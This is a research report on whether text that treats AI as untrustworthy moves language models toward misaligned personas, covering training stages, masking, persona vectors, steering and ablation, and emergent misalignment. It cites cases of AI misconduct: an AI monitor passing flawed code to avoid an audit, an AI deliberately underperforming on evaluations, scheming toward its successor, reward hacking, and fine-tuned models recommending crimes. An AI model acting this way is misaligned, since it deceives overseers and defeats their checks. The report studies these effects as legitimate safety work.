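# Does training text that treats AI as untrustworthy push models toward misaligned personas?

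## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text, and some of the text it learns from is about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a blocklist for AI-related material over a large web corpus, and it flagged 9.3 percent of the data. The blocklist was broad and caught general discussion of AI as well as stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. Some of this material is wary of AI, and safety researchers add to it for good reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to treat their own AI as an "untrusted insider", monitor it and restrict what it can access. This advice is meant for engineers, but once it is on the web it can also become training text.

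If a developer trains a model on thousands of articles by writers who argue that AI systems cannot be trusted, the model will get better at predicting such articles. If a user asks what people think of AI, its answer will be that many distrust it. But does the model itself also become less trustworthy when it answers users? Reading about crooked accountants does not usually lead an accountant to embezzle, but a language model's position is different because it got its picture of an AI assistant from text in the first place.

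The technical counterpart of "less trustworthy" is "misaligned". Shah and colleagues call an AI system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned bias.

### How text changes a model

Developers build a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and academic papers. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A shorter stage of training on long documents comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it receives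 and has no settled habit of answering questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests. Preference tuning then takes pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, training on documents took about 47 days and everything after that took about nine.

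Midtraining, the stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, is relevant because developers can add documents about AI there fairly cheaply. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models on documents discussing a Model Spec, the developer's written account of how a model should behave. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed.

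The arithmetic is the same in pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the next word after "AI systems cannot be" is "trusted", and the model gave that word a probability of 1 percent, the loss is 4.6; at 50 percent it would have been 0.7. An optimizer then works out, for each of the model's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output), which small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. In its simplest form:

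$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, t_j for the token at position j, η for the step size, and m_j for a switch that decides whether that token counts toward the update. The formula is the same whether the text states an opinion or a fact, and whether it reports conduct or gives an example to follow. The update makes the text more probable. Any change in how the model treats users is a side effect, which is possible because the model uses the same weights for every task.

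The switch m_j, called the mask, is 1 for every token in ordinary documents. In conversations, it is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for tokens in the user's messages, as *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes for a collection of open instruction datasets. So the effect of a sentence like "AI systems cannot be trusted" depends a good deal on where it appears. If it appears in an article, the model learns to produce it. If it appears in the assistant's reply, the model learns to say it as the assistant. If it appears in a user's message or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), the mask removes it from the loss, so the model does not learn to produce it.

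A masked sentence still affects training. The reply's probabilities depend on all the text before it, so the model learns what kind of answer follows a distrustful instruction, and the update also changes the weights that process the instruction.

Masking is also a convention that researchers can relax. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) replaced the switch with two adjustable weights, one for prompt tokens and one for response tokens, and trained 525 models across the possible settings. The usual weights, 0 for prompts and 1 for responses, rarely gave the best model. In many cases, a base model got better at following instructions after training with the response weight set to 0, so that it learned from the prompts alone. Training on text outside the assistant's responses can therefore change how the model responds. The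 prompts in that study were ordinary requests, so it doesn't show whether text that expresses distrust of AI has a similar effect.

### Activations and personas

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations change from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a model computes between the words going in and the words coming out. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to something a person can name.

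Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Using 200 contrasting pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English, they averaged the model's activations on each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and they tested whether a new statement was true by measuring how far its activation pointed along that direction. The test was right about 95 percent of the time on simple statements about other subjects, such as cities.

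Researchers have used related methods to find directions for character traits. A text predictor should have such directions because predicting text well often requires modeling the characters in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A whole corpus contains many characters, including real people, fictional villains, forum regulars and robots. A persona is a character with consistent traits that the model can represent and speak as.

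On their account, post-training refines one of the characters the model can already play, the Assistant, and users then talk mostly to that character. Anthropic admits that even the people shaping the Assistant do not fully know what it is, because many associations in the training data also shape it in ways they cannot directly control.

Some of those associations come from stories about AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its private reasoning with a line they had written about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged that goal, and infer that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining data. Because the prompt strongly suggests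 a villain, the result shows that the model can produce such a character but is little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how completely the persona picture explains what assistants do.

The thousands of articles that express distrust of AI are usually written in the voice of a wary human, so learning to predict them, if anything, makes the model better at writing as a wary human. But the articles also describe AI systems, and a model that plays an AI system may apply those descriptions to its own role.

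### Testing what documents teach

The direct test would be to pretrain one model with the articles and another without them. Tice and colleagues did something close to this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, and each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Most researchers use a shortcut called synthetic-document fine-tuning. They have one model write many documents that take a claim for granted, then train another model on those documents as though they were more pretraining text.

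Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and extract key facts from it. For each fact, a language model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, comes up with specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them for realism. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is already an assistant, on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and mask it. Without the tag and the web pages, the model too readily brings up the implanted fact in response to unrelated questions.

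Whether the model then believes the claim depends on the definition of belief. Wang and colleagues say a model believes something if it acts accordingly in a wide range of contexts. Slocum and colleagues use stricter tests. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, they ask it to write code for a smart oven and check whether it uses that temperature without being given it. They also have a second model argue against the false claim for four turns, and they check whether the trained model's activations on the claim resemble its activations on true ones. Beliefs in moderately plausible falsehoods often pass all these tests, but beliefs in absurd ones do not. For example, a model trained on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage containing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating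 a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that researchers can't assume a model holds a belief just because they trained it to.

The claim that AI systems cannot be trusted should be easy to train into a model, unlike an inverse-cube law, because it contradicts no basic knowledge and many people have already written it. The larger worry is that the shortcut differs from pretraining in scale and timing. A typical run of this kind takes a finished assistant and, at the end of training, trains it on tens of millions of tokens about one subject. In pretraining, remarks about AI are scattered through trillions of tokens, before any assistant exists. A result from the shortcut is evidence about pretraining only if this difference does not matter much.

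### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Somebody who says that distrustful text "makes models misaligned" could mean any of three things.

The *belief claim* is that the text changes what the model believes about AI. This is ambiguous, since a model may learn that people distrust AI without learning that AI deserves distrust. A research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, found a similar gap between learning what a model is said to believe and adopting that belief. The note trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. The model learned what "Qwen3" believes, but repeated the falsehood as its own only some of the time. It did so more often when the system prompt told it that it was Qwen, and much less often when the error could hurt the user. The note counts this as a negative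 result, having considered a much stronger effect plausible.

The *behaviour claim* is that the text changes what the model does, and there is evidence for it. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, report preliminary results from training on documents that discuss, but don't demonstrate, Claude's tendency to reward hack (to exploit flaws in how a task is scored). The documents made reward hacking more common in some cases and less common in others. Tice and colleagues tested the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, that models behave badly partly because their training text says AIs do. When they added synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs to pretraining, the base model's rate of choosing the misaligned option in two-option test questions rose from 45 to 51 percent. Both experiments used text about what AIs do rather than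 text that regards them with suspicion.

The *mechanism claim* is that text treating AI as untrustworthy changes a model's behaviour through a misaligned-persona direction, a direction in activation space that makes the model behave maliciously when researchers amplify it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports such a direction in GPT-4o and links it to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Those examples were bad answers from the assistant itself, whereas the mechanism claim is that articles by worried humans push the model the same way.

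This report is about the last claim, the mechanism claim, which evidence for the belief claim or the behaviour claim does not establish. Documents can change a model's behaviour without giving it a malicious persona. In the Qwen experiments, for example, documents stating that Qwen often uses the name "Thorne" led the model to use it more. The rise that Tice and colleagues measured may also have occurred without a malicious persona. It appeared on questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents had covered, but not on a second, held-out set. A model that had simply learned what AIs tend to do in those scenarios would produce the same pattern. Supporting the mechanism claim requires measuring the activations before and after training, finding a shift along the direction, and showing that undoing the shift undoes the behaviour.

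The distinction also changes which failures to expect. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. If distrustful articles work through the same direction, the model should also give bad answers on subjects that have nothing to do with AI. If it has only learned a fact about how AI assistants behave in certain situations, the bad answers should be limited to those situations and similar ones.

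## What counts as text that treats AI as untrustworthy

People who worry about AI in training data mostly have in mind text in which an AI does something bad. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* includes Terminator-style fiction and nearly anything else that describes how AI might misbehave, though it also quotes the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, who says the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical". The claim examined here is broader, because text can treat AI as untrustworthy without describing any misbehaviour. An example is a column whose writer says she would never let an AI near her bank account.

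In this report, *suspicion text* means text that expresses distrust of AI or shows somebody distrusting it. *Misconduct text* means text that shows or reports an AI behaving badly. A text can fit either definition or both.

Philosophers make the same distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A boss can distrust an honest clerk or trust an embezzler. Distrust is also more than a lack of trust, because someone can have neither attitude toward a person. A scale of attitudes to AI therefore needs a neutral value in the middle.

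### Attitude and conduct

The invented examples below are all about a bookkeeping AI and its owner, Ruth. The rows show the attitude toward the AI, and the columns show what the AI does.

| | Harmful conduct | Honest conduct | Conduct not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious** | Ruth never trusted the bookkeeping AI, and in March she caught it hiding a loss. | Ruth never trusted the bookkeeping AI. She checked its entries for a year and found every one correct. | Ruth would not let an AI near the books. |
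| **Neutral** | The bookkeeping AI hid a loss of $4,000 in March. | The bookkeeping AI reported a loss of $4,000 in March. | The firm bought a bookkeeping AI in March. |
| **Trusting** | Ruth left the books to the AI, sure that it was honest. It had been hiding losses since March. | Ruth left the books to the AI, and it told her about the loss the same day. | Ruth was happy to leave the books to an AI. |

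Suspicion text fills the top row of the grid and misconduct text fills the first column, so they overlap in only one of the nine cells. A writer can combine any attitude with any conduct, but the combinations probably aren't equally common, since people who distrust AI tend to cite something an AI did as their reason.

The distinction in the last column is the hardest to maintain. The statement "AI cannot be trusted" describes no act, but it suggests what an AI would do given the chance. This limits how far anyone can separate attitude from conduct, though distrust does not always imply a prediction of wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jason D'Cruz's point that a person can distrust a salesperson at the door without predicting that the salesperson will do anything wrong. Distrust can also rest on a belief that someone is careless, and D'Cruz's definition includes people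 who seem malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity.

"Check its sums, it's bad with numbers" and "It is only pretending to help you" both express distrust of an AI, but only the second describes a malicious character. If text expressing distrust affects a model's persona by evoking such a character, the second sentence should have more effect than the first. Anyone sorting documents for an experiment should therefore record whether each one presents the AI as untrustworthy and, if so, why.

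### Who is speaking, and about whom

Suspicion text comes in several forms, and they differ in what a model learns from them.

The simplest kind is a general claim about AI, such as a columnist's statement that no AI deserves our confidence, or a security guide's instruction that engineers treat their own model as an untrusted insider. Both examples have human speakers and describe AI systems as a class, which includes the model in training. When the claim appears in an article, the model learns to predict it as a wary human's words, but when it appears in an assistant's reply, the model learns to make the claim about itself.

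Humans also write pessimistic forecasts about AI systems that do not exist yet and are usually far more capable than the model in training. It is unclear whether a model would apply such descriptions to itself, but again it learns to predict every token. Forecasts also easily become misconduct text. "We will probably lose control of these systems" mentions no act by an AI, but *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI takeover, describes specific schemes by specific AI systems. Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on a passage from the scenario that contains both suspicion of AI and conduct that would justify that suspicion: an AI called Agent-4 proceeds "more cautiously this time, so as not to vindicate the worriers", while it works out how to align its successor to itself.

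In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, responds to the charge that writing of this kind makes models worse. It argues that one more story would make little difference, since there are already thousands about good AIs and thousands about bad ones, and that AI companies could leave misalignment scenarios out of their training data if later experiments show a real problem. The first argument is reasonable for one author deciding whether to publish, but it does not address the combined effect of everything such authors write. The second assumes that the scenarios cause the damage. If distrust has an effect of its own, a company that removed every scenario would still be training on the essays that say AI is untrustworthy.

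In scenes where people test or accuse an AI, the speakers are a narrator and the characters, and the text describes one particular AI, usually fictional. A model trained on such a scene learns to predict both the accusation and the AI's response. In a science-fiction passage that Tice and colleagues generated, for example, evaluators test an AI named Nysa for dangerous capabilities, and Nysa notices and deliberately underperforms. The AI's conduct deserves the most attention in these scenes because it gives the model an example of how an AI acts under suspicion, which a columnist's complaint does not.

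The last form is a system prompt that tells an assistant it is under suspicion, such as "You are an untrusted model. We log everything you do and assume that you may try to deceive us." The developer is speaking and "you" is the assistant, so the text clearly describes the assistant. Fine-tuning usually masks the prompt, so the model learns to predict only the reply. Tice and colleagues turned masking off in their supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained that way would also learn to predict a distrustful prompt.

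Some wary system prompts express distrust of the text an assistant is given, rather than of the assistant. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), a language model judges candidate responses, and one version of its system prompt warns that the response is untrusted and may attempt to manipulate the verdict. The prompt relies on the model to resist that manipulation. A researcher who collected distrustful prompts by searching for the word "untrusted" would pick up prompts like this one along with prompts that distrust the assistant.

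### Hard cases

*A safety paper that describes deception in a neutral tone.* One document from Tice and colleagues is a mock research paper about an AI that reviews another AI's code. The reviewer finds a flaw that could let intruders into a data center, but passes the code as safe to avoid an audit. This is misconduct text despite its dry tone. The author's attitude is neutral, but the paper calls the arrangement "untrusted monitoring" and the reviewer acts under threat of an audit, so the text also shows an AI that people do not fully trust. It belongs in the top left cell. A paper in the same tone about an AI whose honesty nobody had questioned would belong in the neutral row.

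A workable rule is to count monitoring as distrust only where the text connects it with doubts about the AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the more people monitor and constrain someone, perhaps past some threshold, the less they trust that person, but banks also audit clerks whom nobody suspects.

In some stories, the suspicion of an AI proves unfounded. For example, a crew blames the ship's computer for a death, and in the last chapter the doctor confesses. The story as a whole is suspicion text without misconduct by the AI, but a model may never process it as a whole. Tice and colleagues pretrained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages, so a novel's accusation and confession would fall into different sequences, and the computer would look guilty in the earlier one. Labels should therefore be given to the stretch of text that the model processes at once.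 For long documents, these labels may differ from the one a human reader would give the whole book.

A distrustful prompt can be followed by an honest answer. For example, a system prompt warns the assistant that its developer expects it to lie, the user asks whether it finished a task, and the assistant admits that it did not. This conversation is suspicion text with honest conduct. If the prompt is masked, the model is trained to predict only the honest reply, so it directly learns to tell the truth when its developer doubts it. If the reply were a lie, the model would learn to lie in the same situation. A label based only on the prompt would not distinguish these two cases.

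A story in which a villain calls the AI a liar counts as suspicion text, because the definition doesn't require the distrustful person to be right or likeable. The story may still leave readers thinking better of the AI, since they tend to discount what villains say. The accusation makes it misconduct text only if the story presents the lie as something that happened, not if it leaves the matter unsettled. An experiment should record whether the distrust comes from the author or only from a character, because the two could easily have different effects.

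Placing text on the conduct axis also takes judgment. In one test question from Tice and colleagues, a suspicious user asks an assistant whether hidden instructions are influencing its answers, and the assistant has been told not to reveal its system prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the questions, labeled being open about the instructions as the aligned choice, but GPT-5.2 picked the option that followed the orders. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions are ambiguous in this way, although GPT-5.2 picked the option labeled misaligned less than 1 percent of the time overall.

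### A monitored AI that tells the truth

Some published training data treats AI with suspicion even when the AI does nothing wrong. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reproduces the opening of "The Watcher Within", a synthetic film summary from the dataset by Tice and colleagues. In it, an AI monitor named Astra reviews code written by another AI, Quill, in a high-security data center. The summary places the AI monitors in "the shadows of untrusted monitoring", and the observer has to choose between deception and truth and chooses to be transparent. The paper also reproduces a mock news feature in which an AI monitor finds a subtle security flaw in a peer's code and keeps silent.

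"The Watcher Within" belongs in the suspicious row and the honest column, but it is a mild example. Nobody accuses Astra of anything in the published opening, and the distrust comes from the setting. Tice and colleagues instructed the generating model to explain why the AI acted as it did and why it would not take the alternative, so a document about an honest AI usually discusses the dishonest option too. Although no misconduct takes place in "The Watcher Within", training on it still exposes a model to discussion of deception by AI.

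### Distrust of the people who use AI

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained models on synthetic documents that describe people as mainly using AI chatbots to exploit others. These documents are not suspicion text, because they teach a model to distrust its users rather than AI.

Text meant to describe only people's actions or attitudes can also describe what an AI did. If a document describes a researcher who uses an assistant to produce a literature review that misleads funders, the assistant has taken part in the deception, and a model might learn something about assistants from it. Kumar and colleagues checked for this with a second corpus that suppressed descriptions of what the assistant does. Suspicion text needs the same precaution, since an account of why people distrust an AI can easily include something the AI did.

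### Why mixed corpora cannot separate the two

Suppose that a researcher trains one model on a corpus where people distrust AI and the AI misbehaves, and another on a corpus with neither. Let S be 1 if the documents contain suspicion and 0 if they do not, and let M be 1 if the AI misbehaves and 0 if it behaves honestly. The rate of misaligned answers after training is then

$$Y = Y_0 + aS + bM + cSM$$

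where *a* is the effect of suspicion alone, *b* is the effect of misconduct alone, and *c* is any extra effect of having both together. The two models differ by *a* + *b* + *c*. If that sum is 6 percentage points, all 6 might come from the misconduct, or all 6 from the suspicion. A larger corpus of the same kind would measure the sum more precisely and leave the split just as uncertain.

The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to filter web text removed any document with a term such as "Redwood Research" or "RLHF", and any document that paired a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". One document it caught was a news report about a public meeting on military AI at Carnegie Mellon University, where people raised concerns but no AI did anything wrong. The filter therefore removed suspicion text, misconduct text and neutral technical writing together. The model trained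 on the filtered data chose misaligned options less often, but we can't tell from this result which of the three removals was responsible.

Their synthetic documents are much better controlled, but for a different comparison. The generating model received a situation, the action the AI took and the action it did not take, and the researchers swapped the two actions to get the opposite kind of document. Any distrust in the situation is the same in both kinds, so subtracting one result from the other cancels *a* and leaves the effect of conduct. Comparing the honest documents with no extra documents does not isolate *a* either, because the honest documents add honest conduct and a lot of discussion of AI safety along with whatever suspicion they contain. Estimating *a* requires comparing texts from the same column of the grid, such as a year of correct entries by Ruth's bookkeeping AI, told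 once with her doubts and once without them.

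## Persona directions, and how harmful fine-tuning moves a model along them

To test whether doubts like Ruth's change a model through a malicious persona, a researcher has to find that persona in the model's activations and measure how far training moved the model toward it.

### Finding a direction from contrasting answers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, this list holds 5,120 numbers for each token, so a persona direction in that model is a direction in a 5,120-dimensional space.

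One way to find such a direction starts from a trait that the researcher names in advance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the recipe, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait (evil, say) and one that discourages it. The model under study then answers questions under both. The researchers average each answer's activations over its tokens at one layer and then subtract, as with the direction for true statements:

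$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here a_i is the average activation for answer i, S⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, and S⁻ is the set of answers that do not. Because the answers in both sets are to the same questions, their subject matter largely cancels out.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used this method to find a direction for altruism in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They wrote 50 moral dilemmas with Claude's help, collected altruistic and selfish answers to each, and kept only the pairs that a second model scored as clearly different. They also built a direction for how altruistic the model expects other players to be. This direction changed the model's predictions about others more than the altruism direction did, so a model represents its own conduct and its expectations of others partly separately.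 An article about deceitful AI systems could therefore change what a model expects of AI systems without moving the model along the direction for its own conduct.

The method can confuse persona with wording, because evil answers differ from kind ones in both. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as cautious. Any difference in activations then reflects who the model has been told is speaking. Nadaf did this in four domains, including medicine and code, and kept the four strongest directions in each. The four sets overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would.

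### Finding a direction by looking for what changed

The other method needs no named trait. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions taken from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a direction, f_i(h) is the strength of that direction in this activation, b is a constant, and almost all of the f_i are zero for any given token. Each pair of a strength and a direction is an SAE feature. To find the features that fine-tuning has changed, researchers run the same set of prompts E through the model before and after, and rank the features by how much their average strength rose:

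$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\left[\,f_i^{\text{after}}(x) - f_i^{\text{before}}(x)\,\right]$$

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this method on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. This is the full paper behind OpenAI's summary, and its Wang is not the one who studied synthetic documents. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They trained it on the base model with pretraining text because they thought the features that matter for generalization form during pretraining.

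### The projection shift

Once a researcher has a direction, measuring movement along it takes one line of arithmetic. Scale v to length 1 and call the result v̂. Then take the model's mean activation on a fixed set of texts before and after training:

$$\text{shift} = (\bar a_{\text{after}} - \bar a_{\text{before}})\cdot \hat v, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\text{shift}}{\lVert \bar a_{\text{after}} - \bar a_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

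Suppose a model has only two numbers in its residual stream and its misaligned-persona direction is (0.6, 0.8). Before training, its mean activation is (1.0, 0.5), and the projection onto that direction is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.00. After training, the mean is (1.4, 0.7) and the projection is 1.40, so the projection shift is 0.40. The mean activation moved by (0.4, 0.2), a distance of 0.447. The cosine between this movement and the persona direction is 0.40 / 0.447 = 0.89, so most of the movement was along the persona direction.

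Researchers need to measure both how far training shifts a model along a persona direction and the cosine between that direction and the overall change in activations. A large overall change can produce a large shift even if little of it points along the persona direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers trained the model on insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest LoRA adapter shifted the model by +15.1 along their misaligned-persona direction, and full fine-tuning shifted it by −16.1. These shifts are similar in size, but full fine-tuning changed the activations much more overall, so its cosine was only −0.10, compared with +0.17 for the LoRA adapter.

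A cosine of 0.17 is roughly twelve times what a random direction would typically have with any given movement in 5,120 dimensions, which is about 0.014. In two dimensions, 0.17 would be unremarkable.

The measured shift also depends on the texts used to measure it. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the measurement on 200 ordinary answers unrelated to misalignment, every version of the instruction-tuned model had moved *away* from the persona, including the ones that misbehaved, but the order of the versions stayed the same. A shift is therefore most informative when compared with the shift of a matched control model. Without that comparison, a positive shift after training on distrustful articles would mean little.

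### How weights move along a direction in activations

Training changes a model's weights, while a persona direction is in the space of its activations, so it is a little misleading to say that training "moves a model along" the direction.

The two are connected by multiplication. A layer's last step multiplies some input x by a matrix of weights W and adds the product to the residual stream. If training changes W by ΔW, and x stays the same, the activation's reach along the direction changes by

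$$\hat v^{\top}\, \Delta W\, x$$

The model has "moved along" the direction if this number tends to be positive for the inputs it gets.

Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of the weight change from fine-tuning (ΔW) wrote along their persona direction, relative to a random direction. The ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either.

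Keeping weight updates from writing along persona directions does not necessarily stop the model from moving along them. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice while deleting the persona directions from its activations at every step, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Deleting random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Deleting the persona directions from the weight updates instead had no effect, with 26.6 percent of answers misaligned against 26.7 percent without the deletion. One plausible reason is that training also changes earlier layers, which changes the inputs to later ones, so the model can reach the same activations by another route. Anyone testing whether articles that treat AI as untrustworthy move a model toward a persona should therefore measure activations, and not only look for the direction in the weights.

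The deletion that produced the fall to zero also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the deletion may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless character.

### Testing whether the direction causes anything

A model's projection onto a persona direction may shift alongside a change in behaviour without causing it, because training changes many things at once. To test for a causal effect, researchers shift the model's activations along the direction and check whether its behaviour changes.

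In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive α should bring out the trait and a negative one should suppress it. When Sun and Zhang steered their model toward altruism in a game where it could share $100, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Steering it away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects, and strong negative steering sometimes made it more generous. Nadaf steered a Qwen model that had no harmful fine-tuning toward the persona directions. Its rate of misaligned answers rose with steering strength from 0 to 45.4 percent, while a random vector of the same length produced none. The random control is necessary because strong steering in any direction can make a model incoherent, and incoherent answers can look misaligned.

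Ablation removes the direction instead:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

In the toy example, ablation turns (1.4, 0.7) into (0.56, −0.42), which has no component along (0.6, 0.8).

Steering a model along a direction can produce misaligned answers even if that direction did not cause the misalignment seen after fine-tuning, so ablation is needed to test the cause. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time. Ablating the direction they had found in its own misaligned answers lowered the rate to 10 percent. They also tested a persona vector made from the original model with Chen and colleagues' method. Adding that vector to other models produced misaligned answers, but ablating it from the medical model did not reduce them. A study of suspicion text that used only steering would show that a malicious direction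 exists, which researchers already know, but not that the articles had acted through it.

### The Assistant Axis and capping

A model can also stop behaving like an assistant without becoming malicious. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this more general kind of movement in three open models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and demon, and recorded its mean activation in each. The largest difference among the roles was how much they resembled the model's default character. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over the roles:

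$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

A low projection on this axis means the model has moved away from its default assistant character, which is a warning sign. In one experiment, Qwen 3 32B was given a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further the role was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection therefore does not show which character has replaced the default one. If training on articles that treat AI as untrustworthy lowered a model's projection, the model might have become malicious, or it might only have become more literary.

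Capping tests whether movement along the axis matters. It sets a minimum τ and tops up any activation that falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat v \cdot \min(h \cdot \hat v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the Assistant Axis were (0.6, 0.8) and τ were 1.2, an activation of (1.0, 0.5) would have a projection of 1.0 onto the axis, so capping would add 0.2 times the axis and give (1.12, 0.66). An activation whose projection was already at least 1.2 would not change. Lu and colleagues capped activations at several layers at once while users tried to make the models play harmful characters. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

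Lu and colleagues also found that, during a conversation, coding questions kept a model near the top of the axis, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on its own nature moved it down. In one of their examples of such pressure, the user openly doubts the model's sincerity: "You're still hedging, still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine". This shift comes from prompting an already trained model and disappears when the conversation ends, but it suggests that suspicion of an AI's sincerity can affect its persona at least for a while.

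### From insecure code to a toxic persona

In the best-studied case of training that moves a model toward a malicious persona, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that an assistant answered with insecure code, without disclosing that it was insecure. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nadaf's summary, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect went away, so the apparent intent of whoever wrote the code must have caused much of it.

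Wang and colleagues extended this from code to eight kinds of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each kind, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set.

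They then asked each copy 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. Ten are about health, seven ask for advice in ways that invite an unethical answer, and seven ask for the model's opinions. The rest cover dangerous activities, power, vulnerable users, the model's view of humans, and small talk such as "hey I feel bored". Another copy of GPT-4o graded an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Merely wishing for more power did not count.

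Fine-tuning on every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers never did. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. The results were similar in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so harmful fine-tuning does not cause misalignment simply by undoing that training.

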